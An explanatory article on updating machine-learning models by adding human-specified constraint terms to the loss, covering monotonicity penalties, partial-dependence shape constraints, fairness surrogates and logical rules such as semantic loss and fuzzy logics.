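# Updating Models from Feedback by Adding Human-Specified Constraints to the Loss Function

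## What does it mean to update a model by adding a person's rule to its loss?

Adding a human-specified constraint to a loss function is a way to change a machine-learning model so that it follows a general rule stated by a person. The person may be a doctor, a regulator or an elected official, and need not know how the model works. An engineer defines a quantity that grows the more the model breaks the rule, adds it to the loss that training already minimises, and trains the model again. Engineers have used the method to keep predictions consistent with physical laws, to reduce differences in how a model treats demographic groups and, more recently, to limit unsafe output from language models.

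### Models, losses and training

A model, in this sense, is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a textbook chapter, starts from the sale price of a house:

price = w_area × area + w_age × age + b

Area and age are the features, the price a past house sold for is its label, and the two weights and the offset b are the parameters. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters instead of three, but the same terms apply. θ usually denotes all the parameters together.

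A loss function measures how badly the predictions miss the labels. For prices, the standard choice is half the squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over the examples, so a miss of 3 adds nine times as much to the loss as a miss of 1. Training looks for the θ with the lowest loss, using gradient descent for almost every modern model. Each step of gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples because using the whole dataset would be far too slow.

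Gradient descent can only minimize a quantity that changes when the model's parameters θ change slightly. A person's rule therefore has no effect on training until someone expresses it as such a quantity.

In symbols, training computes

θ̂ = arg min over θ in Θ of the sum, over all (x, y) in D, of L(x, y; θ)

where D is the dataset, x and y are the features and label of one example, Θ is the set of parameter settings that the search may consider, and θ̂ is the setting it ends with. The whole sum is the task loss, and from here on L alone stands for it.

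### Two levels of feedback, three places to put it

An engineer who wants a different θ̂ can change D, L or Θ. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (2022), by Valerie Chen, Umang Bhatt, Hoda Heidari, Adrian Weller and Ameet Talwalkar, bases a taxonomy on these three options. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) published a revised version under the same title in the journal *Patterns*. They were concerned that doctors, lawyers, policymakers and social workers often know how a model should behave but don't express that knowledge in a form an engineer can use.

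The taxonomy crosses the three kinds of update with two kinds of feedback. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about how a model should behave, while observation-level feedback is a judgement about particular examples. For example, a radiologist might give domain-level feedback by describing which region matters in every X-ray, and observation-level feedback by drawing a box around the fracture in individual X-rays.

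| | Change the data | Change the loss | Change the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-level feedback** | Transform or augment the dataset; generate examples that obey the rule; use the rule to label unlabelled data | Add a constraint, for instance on fairness, interpretability or running time | Choose among a restricted set of models; edit the parameters by hand |
| **Observation-level feedback** | Collect, relabel or reweight examples | Infer a constraint from individual judgements; make some errors cost more than others | Add, remove or redesign features |

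Adding a stated rule to the loss belongs in the middle of the top row. It is easy to confuse with the cell directly below, where the loss also gains a term but an algorithm infers the rule from people's judgments of specific cases. For example, experts might say whether the model should treat the two people in each of several pairs alike. An algorithm can then fit a measure of similarity to their answers and add a fairness term based on it.

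The distinction between the rows is not always clear either, and Chen and colleagues accept that the engineer may have to decide which kind of feedback a remark is. Yang's *Human in the Loop*, a set of Stanford teaching slides that uses the taxonomy, calls the two levels global and local and warns that a careless rule does more damage than a careless label. A general rule is more explicit, but it can affect ten thousand examples at once, whereas an annotator may label a hundred.

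### The official's rule

Chen and colleagues illustrate the three routes with one case. A model estimates how likely a project proposal is to get funding, and a public official asks that this likelihood should increase with population. In mathematical terms the official wants a monotonic relation between one input and the output. An engineer has three ways to act on the request:

- **Data:** add proposals that show the trend, or remove proposals that run against it, and retrain.
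- **Loss:** add a term that penalises the model wherever the predicted likelihood fails to rise with population, and retrain.
- **Parameter space:** search only among parameter settings for which the rule holds.

If the model has years of funding decisions to learn from and they show the trend clearly, it will probably have learned the trend already, and adding the rule will change almost nothing. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that an expert who cares only about accuracy, on new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones, may have little to add to the data. The rule is useful when data are scarce or when the expert wants something besides accuracy. For example, the official may think that past decisions favoured small towns for bad reasons, and so not want the model to copy them.

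Some evidence suggests that a rule of this shape can also improve accuracy. *DIM* (2025) adds a monotonicity penalty for features that experts select, and reports cuts in mean squared error of up to 30%, particularly in deeper networks and on real-world data. This fits with Chen and colleagues' point if the unconstrained networks were fitting accidental patterns, which a correct rule about the direction of a trend would tend to suppress.

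### What the added term does

The basic form, which *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* gives in its 2022 version, is

L′ = L + λR

L is the task loss, as before. R is the constraint term, a differentiable quantity that measures how far the model breaks the rule. For an inequality such as the official's, engineers normally write R so that it is zero when the model satisfies the rule. λ is a non-negative number that sets how much a unit of violation counts relative to a unit of task loss. Training now minimises L′. If the engineer fixes λ before training, it is a penalty weight; other methods adjust λ during training.

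The gradient of L′ is the gradient of L plus λ times the gradient of R, so each training step trades off reducing L against reducing R. Where the model already obeys the rule, R is flat at zero and the step is the same as it would be with L alone.

A toy version of the funding model illustrates the compromise. It has one parameter, w, the slope of predicted funding against population. Suppose past decisions favoured small towns, so the task loss is ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Let R be |w| when w is negative, and zero otherwise.

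With λ = 0, training settles at w = −1, and the model breaks the rule. With λ = 0.5, the task loss pulls the slope w down with strength w + 1, and the constraint term pushes it up with strength 0.5. The two balance at w = −0.5, so the model still breaks the rule, but by half as much. At λ = 1 the slope reaches zero, and it stays there for any larger λ.

Two points from this calculation also apply to real models. First, the official's sentence doesn't determine λ. The shape of the task loss determined that λ = 0.5 was too small and λ = 1 was enough. The official could have specified a tolerable violation, but that is a different number from λ. Second, training stops at a slope of zero. The constraint term is zero there, but the model's funding doesn't depend on population at all, although the official asked for funding to rise with it. An engineer could fix this by making R require a minimum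 slope, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

A rule added to the loss is a soft constraint, meaning that training encourages the model to follow it but does not guarantee that it will. Restricting Θ can give a hard constraint, which the model cannot break except by numerical error. Soft constraints are more common, however. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls the penalty method the "de facto default" for constraints in deep learning, and *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports that researchers often devise a metric for a requirement and add it to the main loss. Part of the method's appeal is that an engineer can keep the existing network and training code and change only a line or two.

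### Constraint, regulariser, corrected label

The word "regulariser" can cause confusion here. A regulariser is a term that engineers add to a loss, most often to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data. *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (2025) observes that authors usually present constraint penalties as a form of regularisation, and Chen and colleagues also describe adding a "regularizer" for the official's rule. The label is algebraically right, since both have the form L + λ × an added term, but the added term comes from a different source in each case.

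Weight decay is the standard general regulariser. It penalises large weights by adding (λ/2)‖w‖², half of λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* motivates it with two noisy thermometers in one room. A model could predict the temperature with weights of 1 and 1 on the two readings, or with 501 and −499. Both pairs sum to 2, and on a small sample the second may fit slightly better by chance. But its squared weights sum to 500,002, compared with 2 for the first pair, so even a tiny λ gives the first pair the lower total loss. The chapter's own experiment trained 200 weights on only 300 examples. After 50 passes over the data, the loss on fresh examples was typically between 1.1 and 1.9 without weight decay, and roughly 0.75 to 1.05 with it.

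Weight decay did this without using any information about thermometers. The same term could be used for houses or funding proposals, so it cannot replace the official's rule. In the toy model above, weight decay with λ = 1 moves the slope from −1 to −0.5, and no value of λ would bring it to zero. If the data had favoured large towns, with the task loss lowest at w = +1, weight decay would have halved that slope too, even though a slope of +1 satisfies the official's rule.

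von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey of ways to build prior knowledge into models, keep the two apart in their notation. They write the objective as a sum of three terms, each with its own weight: a loss on the labels, a general regulariser, and a knowledge-based term that measures how far the model violates what someone already knows. One of their examples is close kin to the funding rule. An oncological surgeon knows from experience that the number of lymph nodes with metastases increases with the size of the tumour, and an engineer can write this as an inequality. They also point out that the knowledge-based term depends on the features and the model but not on the labels. So an engineer could test the official's rule on proposals that nobody has ever decided, or on invented ones that are identical except for the size of the town.

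Correcting a label is a different kind of act again. Dive into Deep Learning places twenty points on the line y = 2x, changes the sixth label from 12 to 10,000, as a typing error might, and fits a line through the origin by squared error. The slope jumps from 2.00 to 22.88. Whoever spots the error and restores the 12 gets the slope of 2.00 back, and has given observation-level feedback: one entry in D has changed and the formula for the loss has not. (Fitting by absolute error also gives 2.00, typing error and all. That does change the loss, but it is a decision about how to treat outliers and expresses no rule about the domain.)

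The official could also give feedback of this kind by going through old proposals and marking those that should have been funded. Enough of these corrections might well produce the trend. But nothing in the training would specify the trend, so the model could fit the corrected labels using some other feature that large towns share. The stated rule, by contrast, doesn't commit the official to a view about any particular proposal.

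The three cases differ in what happens when the official changes their mind. If the official decided that funding should fall with population, the engineer would have to reverse the constraint term. Weight decay would not change, and the labels would stay the same until someone reviewed the proposals again.

### Beyond supervised learning

Chen and colleagues limit their taxonomy to supervised learning, meaning training on labeled examples. They include large language models but exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. That exclusion matters more now than in 2022, because developers train much of a language model's behavior through rewards.

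Researchers had already applied the idea to language models through supervised learning. Yang puts unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, in the same cell of the taxonomy as the official's rule. Ordinary language-model training raises the probability of text that people wrote. Unlikelihood training adds a second objective that lowers the probability of a chosen set of tokens, the word pieces that make up a model's output. If the set consists of tokens that have already appeared, the model repeats itself less.

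The spread to reinforcement learning is more recent. *Position* (2025), which argues against fixed penalty weights, lists safety thresholds for language models among the established uses of weights that adapt during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one such use, following a formulation by Dai and colleagues. Training maximises a helpfulness reward while trying to keep the expected value of a separate safety cost below a user-specified threshold, and the weight on that cost rises when the cost exceeds the threshold. The test model, Pythia-70m, is tiny, so the experiment shows little more than that the algorithm runs on a language model.

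Requests made of language models are also harder to turn into a constraint term. *FeedbackLogs* (2023), which proposes recording what stakeholders ask of a model and what engineers then do about it, gives the example of an end user who demands that a model not be able to generate hate speech. The official's rule relates two numbers that the funding model already handles, but for hate speech, somebody must build a way to score it and decide how much is too much before there is an R to add to L.

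## How are rules about trends and group rates written as loss terms?

For a trend such as the official's, the constraint term comes from the slope of the model's output. Rules about how a model treats groups of people are harder to write as loss terms because they concern counts of decisions, which gradient descent cannot optimize directly.

### Trends

Write f for the predicted likelihood that a proposal gets funding, and p for population. The official wants f to rise with p, or at least never to fall, when everything else about the proposal stays the same. In calculus, this means that the partial derivative ∂f/∂p, the slope of the prediction against population, is never negative. Where the slope is zero or positive there is no violation, and where it is negative its size measures the violation. The expression max(0, −∂f/∂p) covers both cases, and the constraint term is its average over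 n proposals:

R = (1/n) × the sum over proposals of max(0, −∂f/∂p)

Standard training software can calculate these slopes exactly, along with how each slope changes with θ, so R has a gradient. If the trend should fall, the engineer drops the minus sign.

Suppose the slopes at three proposals are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. The violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so R is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. Taking the maximum before averaging keeps the positive slope from cancelling the two negative ones. Averaging the slopes directly would give zero.

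Engineers often square each violation before averaging, which here gives (0 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.033. The smaller number means little by itself, since a larger λ can make up for it. What matters more is how hard each form pushes a slope upwards, meaning how fast R falls as that slope rises:

| Slope | Violation | Push, linear form | Push, squared form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
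| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.200 |

The linear form has the same gradient for every violation, however small, while the squared form's gradient shrinks with the violation, so it acts mostly on the worst ones. At a slope of −0.001, the squared form's gradient would be 0.0007, compared with 0.333 for the linear form.

In the toy model from the previous section, with task loss ½(w + 1)², the linear term brought the slope w to zero at λ = 1. If w² replaces the linear term, training settles at w = −1/(1 + 2λ), which never reaches zero at any finite λ. The slope is −0.33 at λ = 1, −0.048 at λ = 10 and −0.005 at λ = 100. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* gives the general result that a linear penalty can meet the rule exactly at a large enough finite weight, while a squared one generally does so only as the weight goes to infinity.

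*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) uses the linear form for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) uses the squared form in a model that estimates how much of an electronic component's life has been used up. For successive predictions about the same component, it also gives a version without derivatives that penalises the square of any drop from one prediction to the next.

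Even the linear form rarely removes every violation. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* fitted a rising curve to 100 noisy points whose underlying target sloped slightly downward in the middle, and repeated the training 100 times. The slope was negative at 24% of the places checked without a penalty and at 0.6% with a linear penalty. With the penalty, the worst remaining slope was about −0.0003 on average, but only 2 of the 100 runs had no violations, and the average error on the data rose from 0.078 to 0.092. The paper attributes the remaining violations to the flatness of R. Once a slope turns positive, the penalty no longer affects it, so later steps on the task loss can make it negative again. A slope of −0.0003 would hardly matter to the official, but it could matter to a bank that prices options with the model, because a tiny inconsistency between prices can offer other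 traders a riskless profit.

The engineer must also decide where to measure the slopes. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, measured them at the training examples. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead draws points uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs, and raises λ until a separate check proves that the network is monotonic. The catastrophe-bond paper explains why coverage matters. If a continuous slope has the wrong sign at one point, it also has the wrong sign in a small region around that point, so an average penalty that gives weight to every region will be above zero if there is any violation. This holds for the exact average, but a finite sample can miss violations that lie between its points.

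When a model has trend rules for several features, adding the slopes together can hide a violation. The catastrophe-bond model has a separate term and weight for each of its three trends, two where the price must not rise and one where it must not fall. Gupta and colleagues instead added the slopes of all the chosen features before taking the maximum. If the slope is 0.5 for education and −0.2 for working hours, the sum is 0.3 and the term is zero, even though the model breaks the rule on hours. Taking the maximum for each feature separately would give 0.2.

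Gupta and colleagues compared their term with a deep lattice network, which is monotonic by construction. They measured each model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) and the share of examples for which the prediction never moved in the wrong direction as the feature varied across its range.

| Task | Method | AUC | Share of examples obeying the trend | Training time (seconds) |
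|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Loss term | 0.908 | 85.6% | 338 |
| Census income | Lattice network | 0.917 | 100% | 5,586 |
| Airline add-on sales | Loss term | 0.722 | 98.5% | 1,375 |
| Airline add-on sales | Lattice network | 0.708 | 100% | 7,770 |

On the census data, about one person in seven still had a prediction that moved the wrong way somewhere. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the data may not be fully monotonic there and that the lattice network ignores real signals. Even if they are right, someone who stated the rule to overrule the data would count those cases as failures. The airline task had only one monotonic feature, so slopes could not cancel between features, and compliance was much higher. In a separate test on artificial data, letting the monotonicity term dominate training produced flat predictions, much as the toy funding model ended with a slope of zero.

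The accuracy gains that *DIM* reports came from a squared penalty, which cut test error by up to 19.6% on synthetic data that was truly monotonic.

### Known shapes

Sometimes an expert knows the shape of a relationship as well as its direction. For example, concrete gains strength roughly with the logarithm of its age. To write this as a loss term, the engineer needs a single curve of predicted strength against age to compare with the expert's curve. But a model with many inputs can predict a different curve for each combination of the other inputs' values.

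Partial dependence solves this by averaging. To find the funding model's partial dependence at a population of 10,000, the engineer takes every proposal in the dataset, sets its population to 10,000, leaves its other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other populations traces out a curve:

PD(v) = (1/N) × the sum over examples i of f(v, the other features of example i)

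Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train a network so that this curve matches a shape from an expert. The expert supplies a formula, such as a × ln(age) + b, and need not know a and b. The loss is

L′ = (1 − λ)L + λR

where R is the average squared distance between the network's partial dependence and the expert's curve. This is the familiar L + λR on a different scale. The values of λ that they tried, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, correspond to penalty weights of 1/3, 1 and 3.

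Since a and b are unknown, training has two sets of numbers to find, and it alternates between them:

1. Fit the expert's formula directly to the labels, to get starting values for a and b.
2. Hold the curve fixed and train the network on L′ for 50 passes over the data.
3. Hold the network fixed and move a and b so that the curve fits the network's current partial dependence better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

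The network and the curve therefore move towards each other, within the family of shapes that the expert allowed. The engineer can compare them at feature values from the training data, or on an evenly spaced grid that also covers ranges with little data.

Their main test was the Friedman problem, an artificial benchmark in which the answer is known:

y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise

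Claes and colleagues constrained the response to x₀ and x₁ to have the form of a sine. Five further inputs have no effect. They trained networks on 300, 150 and 50 examples and tested each on 10,000 new ones. Every method did worse with less data, but the constrained networks had lower prediction error than the unconstrained ones at all three sizes, and their partial dependence was closer to the truth. Applying the constraint on a grid helped most when data were scarce. At 50 examples, a grid constraint with estimated parameters beat one that used the exact true curve but applied it only at the training points.

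Constraining x₃ and x₄ made very little difference. Their effects are straight lines, which the unconstrained network had already learned from 50 examples. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument, which predicts that a rule adds little when the network can already learn the same pattern from the data.

In a harder test, networks trained without any examples above x₀ = 0.75 were tested in that region. Constraints reduced the drop in accuracy, and applying them on the grid helped far more than applying them at the training points, because the grid extended into the missing region. The same happened with data on real concrete. Networks trained only on samples up to 15 days old did badly on older ones, and applying a constraint only at the training ages helped little or made things worse. With the grid, accuracy came close to that of networks trained on all ages, because the expert's formula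 in effect supplied the information that the missing data would have given.

Claes and colleagues also tested two incorrect formulas. For the Friedman problem they used a sum of three waves that cannot reproduce the true sine exactly, and training with it still beat unconstrained training at every size. For concrete they replaced the logarithm with a square root. This removed the benefit of the constraint within the range of the training data, but beyond 15 days it worked almost as well as the logarithm. Both errors were mild. A square root and a logarithm both rise steeply and then level off, so the expert still had the broad shape right. Neither case tests an expert who believes that a falling relationship rises. With a grid, that mistake would do the most harm where there are no data to correct it.

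Partial dependence is also an average, so opposite slopes can cancel, which they can't do in the slope term. If predicted funding rises with population at a slope of 0.4 for half the proposals and falls at −0.2 for the other half, the partial dependence rises at 0.1 and appears to satisfy the rule. The slope term would still add a penalty of 0.1, because half the proposals violate the rule by 0.2. The official therefore has to say whether the rule applies to proposals on average or to each one. Claes and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest constraining the curves of individual examples as future work.

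### Group rates

Suppose the official asks instead that the model recommend proposals from the north and the south of the country at the same rate. This is demographic parity. With ŷ = 1 for a positive decision and A for the group, it requires

P(ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds also depends on the true label. Both groups must receive positive decisions at the same rate among cases that are really positive, and the same must hold among cases that are really negative. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to the really positive cases.

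Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict. If 60 of 100 northern projects would succeed but only 30 of 100 southern ones, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy equalised odds but recommend 60% of northern projects and 30% of southern ones. It could reach demographic parity only by making mistakes. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, suggest that a college that wants a diverse intake might choose demographic parity, while a bank that wants to give every likely repayer a chance might choose equal opportunity.

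In practice, people usually allow some difference between the groups' rates. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes limits on either the difference between the rates or their ratio. Setting ε = 0.2 for the ratio means the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher, which matches a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. A model that recommends 30% of one group and 60% of the other would fail, because the ratio is 50%.

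Gradient descent can't use the difference between the two rates as a constraint term, because the gradient of that difference is zero almost everywhere. A classifier calculates a score for each case and outputs yes if the score is above a threshold, here zero. If a small change in θ moves a southern project's score from −0.30 to −0.29, the decision is still no and the rate stays the same. Where a score crosses the threshold, the rate jumps and the gradient does not exist.

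Engineers avoid this by replacing each yes or no with a surrogate, a smooth function of the score. One choice is the sigmoid, σ(score) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1 that many classifiers report as a probability. The constraint term then compares the average probability in each group. For equalised odds, it makes this comparison twice, once among examples labelled positive and once among those labelled negative.

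Another common choice is the covariance between group membership and score, which is zero when the groups have the same average score. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that this is equivalent to using the raw score as the surrogate. It is attractive because, for a linear classifier with a standard loss, it keeps the whole problem convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

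### A term that never compares the groups

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* illustrates loss updates with a fairness term of a different kind, from Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*:

R = 1 − the average predicted probability of a positive decision in the protected group

The aim is demographic parity, but the formula leaves out the other group. If the average probability of a positive decision is 0.4 in both groups, parity holds but R is still 0.6. If the average is 0.9 in the protected group and 0.5 in the other, R falls to 0.1 even though the model now favours the protected group by 0.4. R reaches zero only when every member of the protected group has a probability of 1. Training may pass through parity as it reduces R, so the engineer has to find a λ that stops it near that point.

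Slack and colleagues say their term reflects a value assumption that the protected group's rate should go up and the other group's should not come down. In their main example, a positive decision labels a criminal defendant low risk, and they would rather give more black defendants that label than take it away from others. They also needed a term that was quick to calculate, because their method requires second derivatives and learns from a handful of examples. On data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, a network trained with the term reached a ratio of 81% between the groups' rates, with 58% accuracy.

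Their worry about lowering the other group's rate is reasonable. A term that only compares two groups' rates can be satisfied either by raising one or by lowering the other. In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a related effect in image classifiers. Existing fairness methods narrowed performance gaps by making the classifier worse for every group, and worst of all for the groups it had served best. An engineer who wants parity without this outcome could add a second rule that sets a minimum rate for each group, and the official would have to agree to both rules.

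### When the term is satisfied but the rule is not

A term that does compare the groups can still go wrong, because it compares surrogates and not decisions. Take four projects from each region, with yes for any score above zero:

| | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | |
| Share recommended | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| Average score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of σ(score) | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.120 |
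| Average of σ(5 × score) | 0.255 | 0.745 | 0.490 |

The covariance term is zero, so it would add no unfairness penalty during training, even though the model recommends three times as many southern projects as northern ones. The term is zero because one high score in the north and one very low score in the south offset the other scores.

If we add 1.5 to every score, the model recommends all the northern projects and 75% of the southern ones. It now favors the north instead of the south, but the covariance is still zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that linear terms like this one never depend on the model's intercept, the constant added to every score, even though the intercept can change the model's decisions.

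They also found that flexible models make the problem worse. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from a census dataset, varying the limits on model complexity and on the linear fairness term. A tighter fairness limit reduced the true gap for simple models but had no effect for complex ones. They argue that a complex model can balance the average scores by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, as with the −3 in the table, while leaving nearly all the decisions unchanged. In tests on six datasets, the linear terms often worked tolerably with simple classifiers and failed with complex ones, though on a dataset of celebrity faces they failed with both. Their own method, which adjusts the weight until the counted rates match, brought the true gap close to zero on all six datasets, though on the census data it did so with a classifier that gave nearly everyone the same answer.

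One earlier method combines two surrogates to guarantee an upper and a lower limit on the true gap between group rates, but this guarantee does not always help. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both surrogate limits unless the permitted gap was above 1.13. Two rates can never differ by more than 1, so on that dataset the method could work only with limits that every classifier already met.

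Later work has looked for surrogates that approximate the yes-or-no decisions more closely. Yao and colleagues trace much of the error to cases far from the threshold, which made up about 8% of one census dataset and 5% of the Florida defendants. Scores can be any size, so a few such cases can dominate an average. A sigmoid limits each case's contribution to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the score by a constant w first makes the curve steeper, so its outputs are closer to yes-or-no decisions. In the table, w = 5 raises the measured gap from 0.120 to 0.490, almost the true value. If every output is within γ of 0 or 1, each group's average is within γ of its real rate, so the true gap can exceed the measured one by at most 2γ.

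On three real datasets, the steeper sigmoid gave smaller true gaps and more consistent results than the unbounded surrogates, with similar accuracy. But the steepness w cannot be increased indefinitely. At a score of 1, the slope of the surrogate is about 0.20 for w = 1, 0.03 for w = 5 and 0.00000004 for w = 20. A very steep sigmoid is nearly a step function, so it has almost no gradient at most scores, which is the problem the surrogate was meant to fix. Sigmoids are also not convex.

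A close surrogate is of little use if training leaves it well above zero, which a penalty term may do. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) criticises earlier work for proving bounds for models that satisfy a tight limit, then running experiments with a penalty that did not ensure the limit was met. Its own method makes the limit on the surrogate a constraint that the optimiser has to satisfy. Whichever method an engineer uses, checking the result is much easier than training for it, because anyone with the group labels can count the trained model's decisions for each group without needing a gradient.

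## How are logical rules written as loss terms, and can a model satisfy them emptily?

Many of the rules that experts state are logical rules rather than rules about a slope or a group rate. A doctor may say that an obese patient with high blood glucose is at strong risk of diabetes, and a biologist may say that every shark is a fish. These rules combine statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and for any prediction they are either true or false. As with group rates, the engineer needs a surrogate, in this case a number that shrinks smoothly as the rule gets closer to being true.

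### Advice about a region

Support vector machines provided an early way to do this. In its simplest form, a support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to keep a strip on either side of it, the margin, free of examples. Fung and colleagues extended the method to accept advice of the form "every case in this region belongs to class 1". Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, in *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, illustrate this with American health guidelines. A person with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose reading of at least 126 is at strong risk of diabetes, and a person with values of at most 25 and 100 is unlikely to have it. Each guideline marks out a flat-sided region in the space of possible patients, and training minimises

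model complexity + λ × data loss + μ × advice loss

The data loss measures how far labelled patients fall on the wrong side of the margin, and the advice loss measures the same for the regions. The user sets λ and μ according to how much they trust the data and the advice. A region contains infinitely many possible patients, but a theorem about linear inequalities turns the statement about all of them into a short list of conditions on the boundary. The machine can therefore learn from advice even when it has no labelled patients.

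Experts' rules of thumb are often slightly wrong, so Kunapuli and colleagues also let training move and rotate the sides of each region. This requires a third weight, which sets how heavily the loss penalizes these changes. Without the penalty, training could satisfy any piece of advice by shrinking its region until it contained no patients.

In the original method, a model cannot satisfy a rule emptily by making its "if" part false, because that part concerns body mass and glucose, which are inputs the model cannot change. Later methods let the "if" part refer to something the model predicts, so the model can satisfy the rule emptily by predicting that the "if" part is false.

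### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from probabilities. A network outputs, for each statement, a probability that the statement is true. Imagine drawing each statement as true or false at random, independently, with those probabilities. Some draws satisfy the rule and some do not. The semantic loss is

R = −log (probability that a draw satisfies the rule)

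Take the rule that an image belongs to exactly one of three classes, and a network that outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three kinds of draw satisfy the rule:

- only the first class is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only the second is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only the third is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582, and −log 0.582 is about 0.54. The loss would be 0.81 if the network assigned one third to each class, and 0.04 if it assigned 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The term is low when the network strongly favours one class, whichever class that is, so the engineer can apply it to unlabelled images.

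Xu and colleagues tested this in 2018 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With only 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, a plain network classified 78.5% of test digits correctly, and the same network with semantic loss classified 98.4%. An older term that rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%, so about nine-tenths of the gain did not depend on the logic. With every label available, semantic loss made no real difference, because a network that fits its labels already picks exactly one class.

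The logic matters more when the parts of the output must fit together. In another test, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid. Using semantic loss to add the rule that the marked edges must form a path raised the share of answers that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. More than half of the valid paths were still the wrong path.

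Semantic loss is attractive because it depends only on what the rule means, so two formulas that are true in exactly the same situations always get the same loss. But computing it directly from its definition requires adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy the rule, and there can be many to check. A grid of 4 by 4 points has 24 edges, and so about 16.8 million combinations of marked and unmarked edges. Xu and colleagues avoid listing them by first compiling the formula into a circuit, in which each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition. Computing the loss and its gradient then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Some formulas, however, are too hard to compile.

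### One connective at a time

The alternative is to translate each "and", "or" and "if" separately and combine the results, which takes little computation for a formula of any length. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) does this for neural networks. It turns a comparison such as x ≤ y into max(x − y, 0), the same one-sided penalty used for slopes, which is 0 when the comparison is true and grows as the violation gets worse. It then adds the losses of statements joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or".

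Fuzzy logics are much older and come in several versions. They give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 minus the truth value of the whole rule. In the table, p and q are the truth values of P and Q. For DL2, a and b are the losses of P and Q.

| Logic | P and Q | P or Q | If P then Q | "If P then Q" at p = 0.3, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, with Kleene–Dienes "if" | min(p, q) | max(p, q) | max(1 − p, q) | 0.70 |
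| Łukasiewicz | max(0, p + q − 1) | min(1, p + q) | min(1, 1 − p + q) | 0.80 |
| Product, with Reichenbach "if" | pq | p + q − pq | 1 − p + pq | 0.73 |
| DL2 | a + b | ab | rewrite as "not P, or Q" | |

The weakness of translating a rule piece by piece is that the loss depends on how the rule is written. "Exactly one class" can be written as "at least one is true, and no two are true together". With the Łukasiewicz formulas and outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this version has a truth value of 1 and a loss of 0. The equivalent version "only the first, or only the second, or only the third" has a truth value of 0.4 and a loss of 0.6. Semantic loss is 0.54 for both.

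The loss is zero whenever a classifier's outputs sum to 1, not just in this example, because the Łukasiewicz formulas then make the first version of the rule fully true. The model therefore learns nothing from the rule. Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried fuzzy logic on MNIST. One of their two encodings always had a truth value of 1, and the other's stayed within 0.01 of 1.

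A better choice of formulas cannot remove the problem completely. Ideally, "P and P" would score the same as P, the grouping of a long chain of "and"s would not matter, and improving any part of the rule would improve the score of the whole, which helps training. Taking the minimum lacks the third property. With truth values of 0.1 and 0.2, raising the 0.2 to 1 leaves the minimum at 0.1, so training does not push it up. Adding losses, as DL2 does, fixes that but counts a repeated statement twice. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on real numbers has all three properties. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, have since checked the properties of the main logics with a proof assistant and corrected errors in the published literature.

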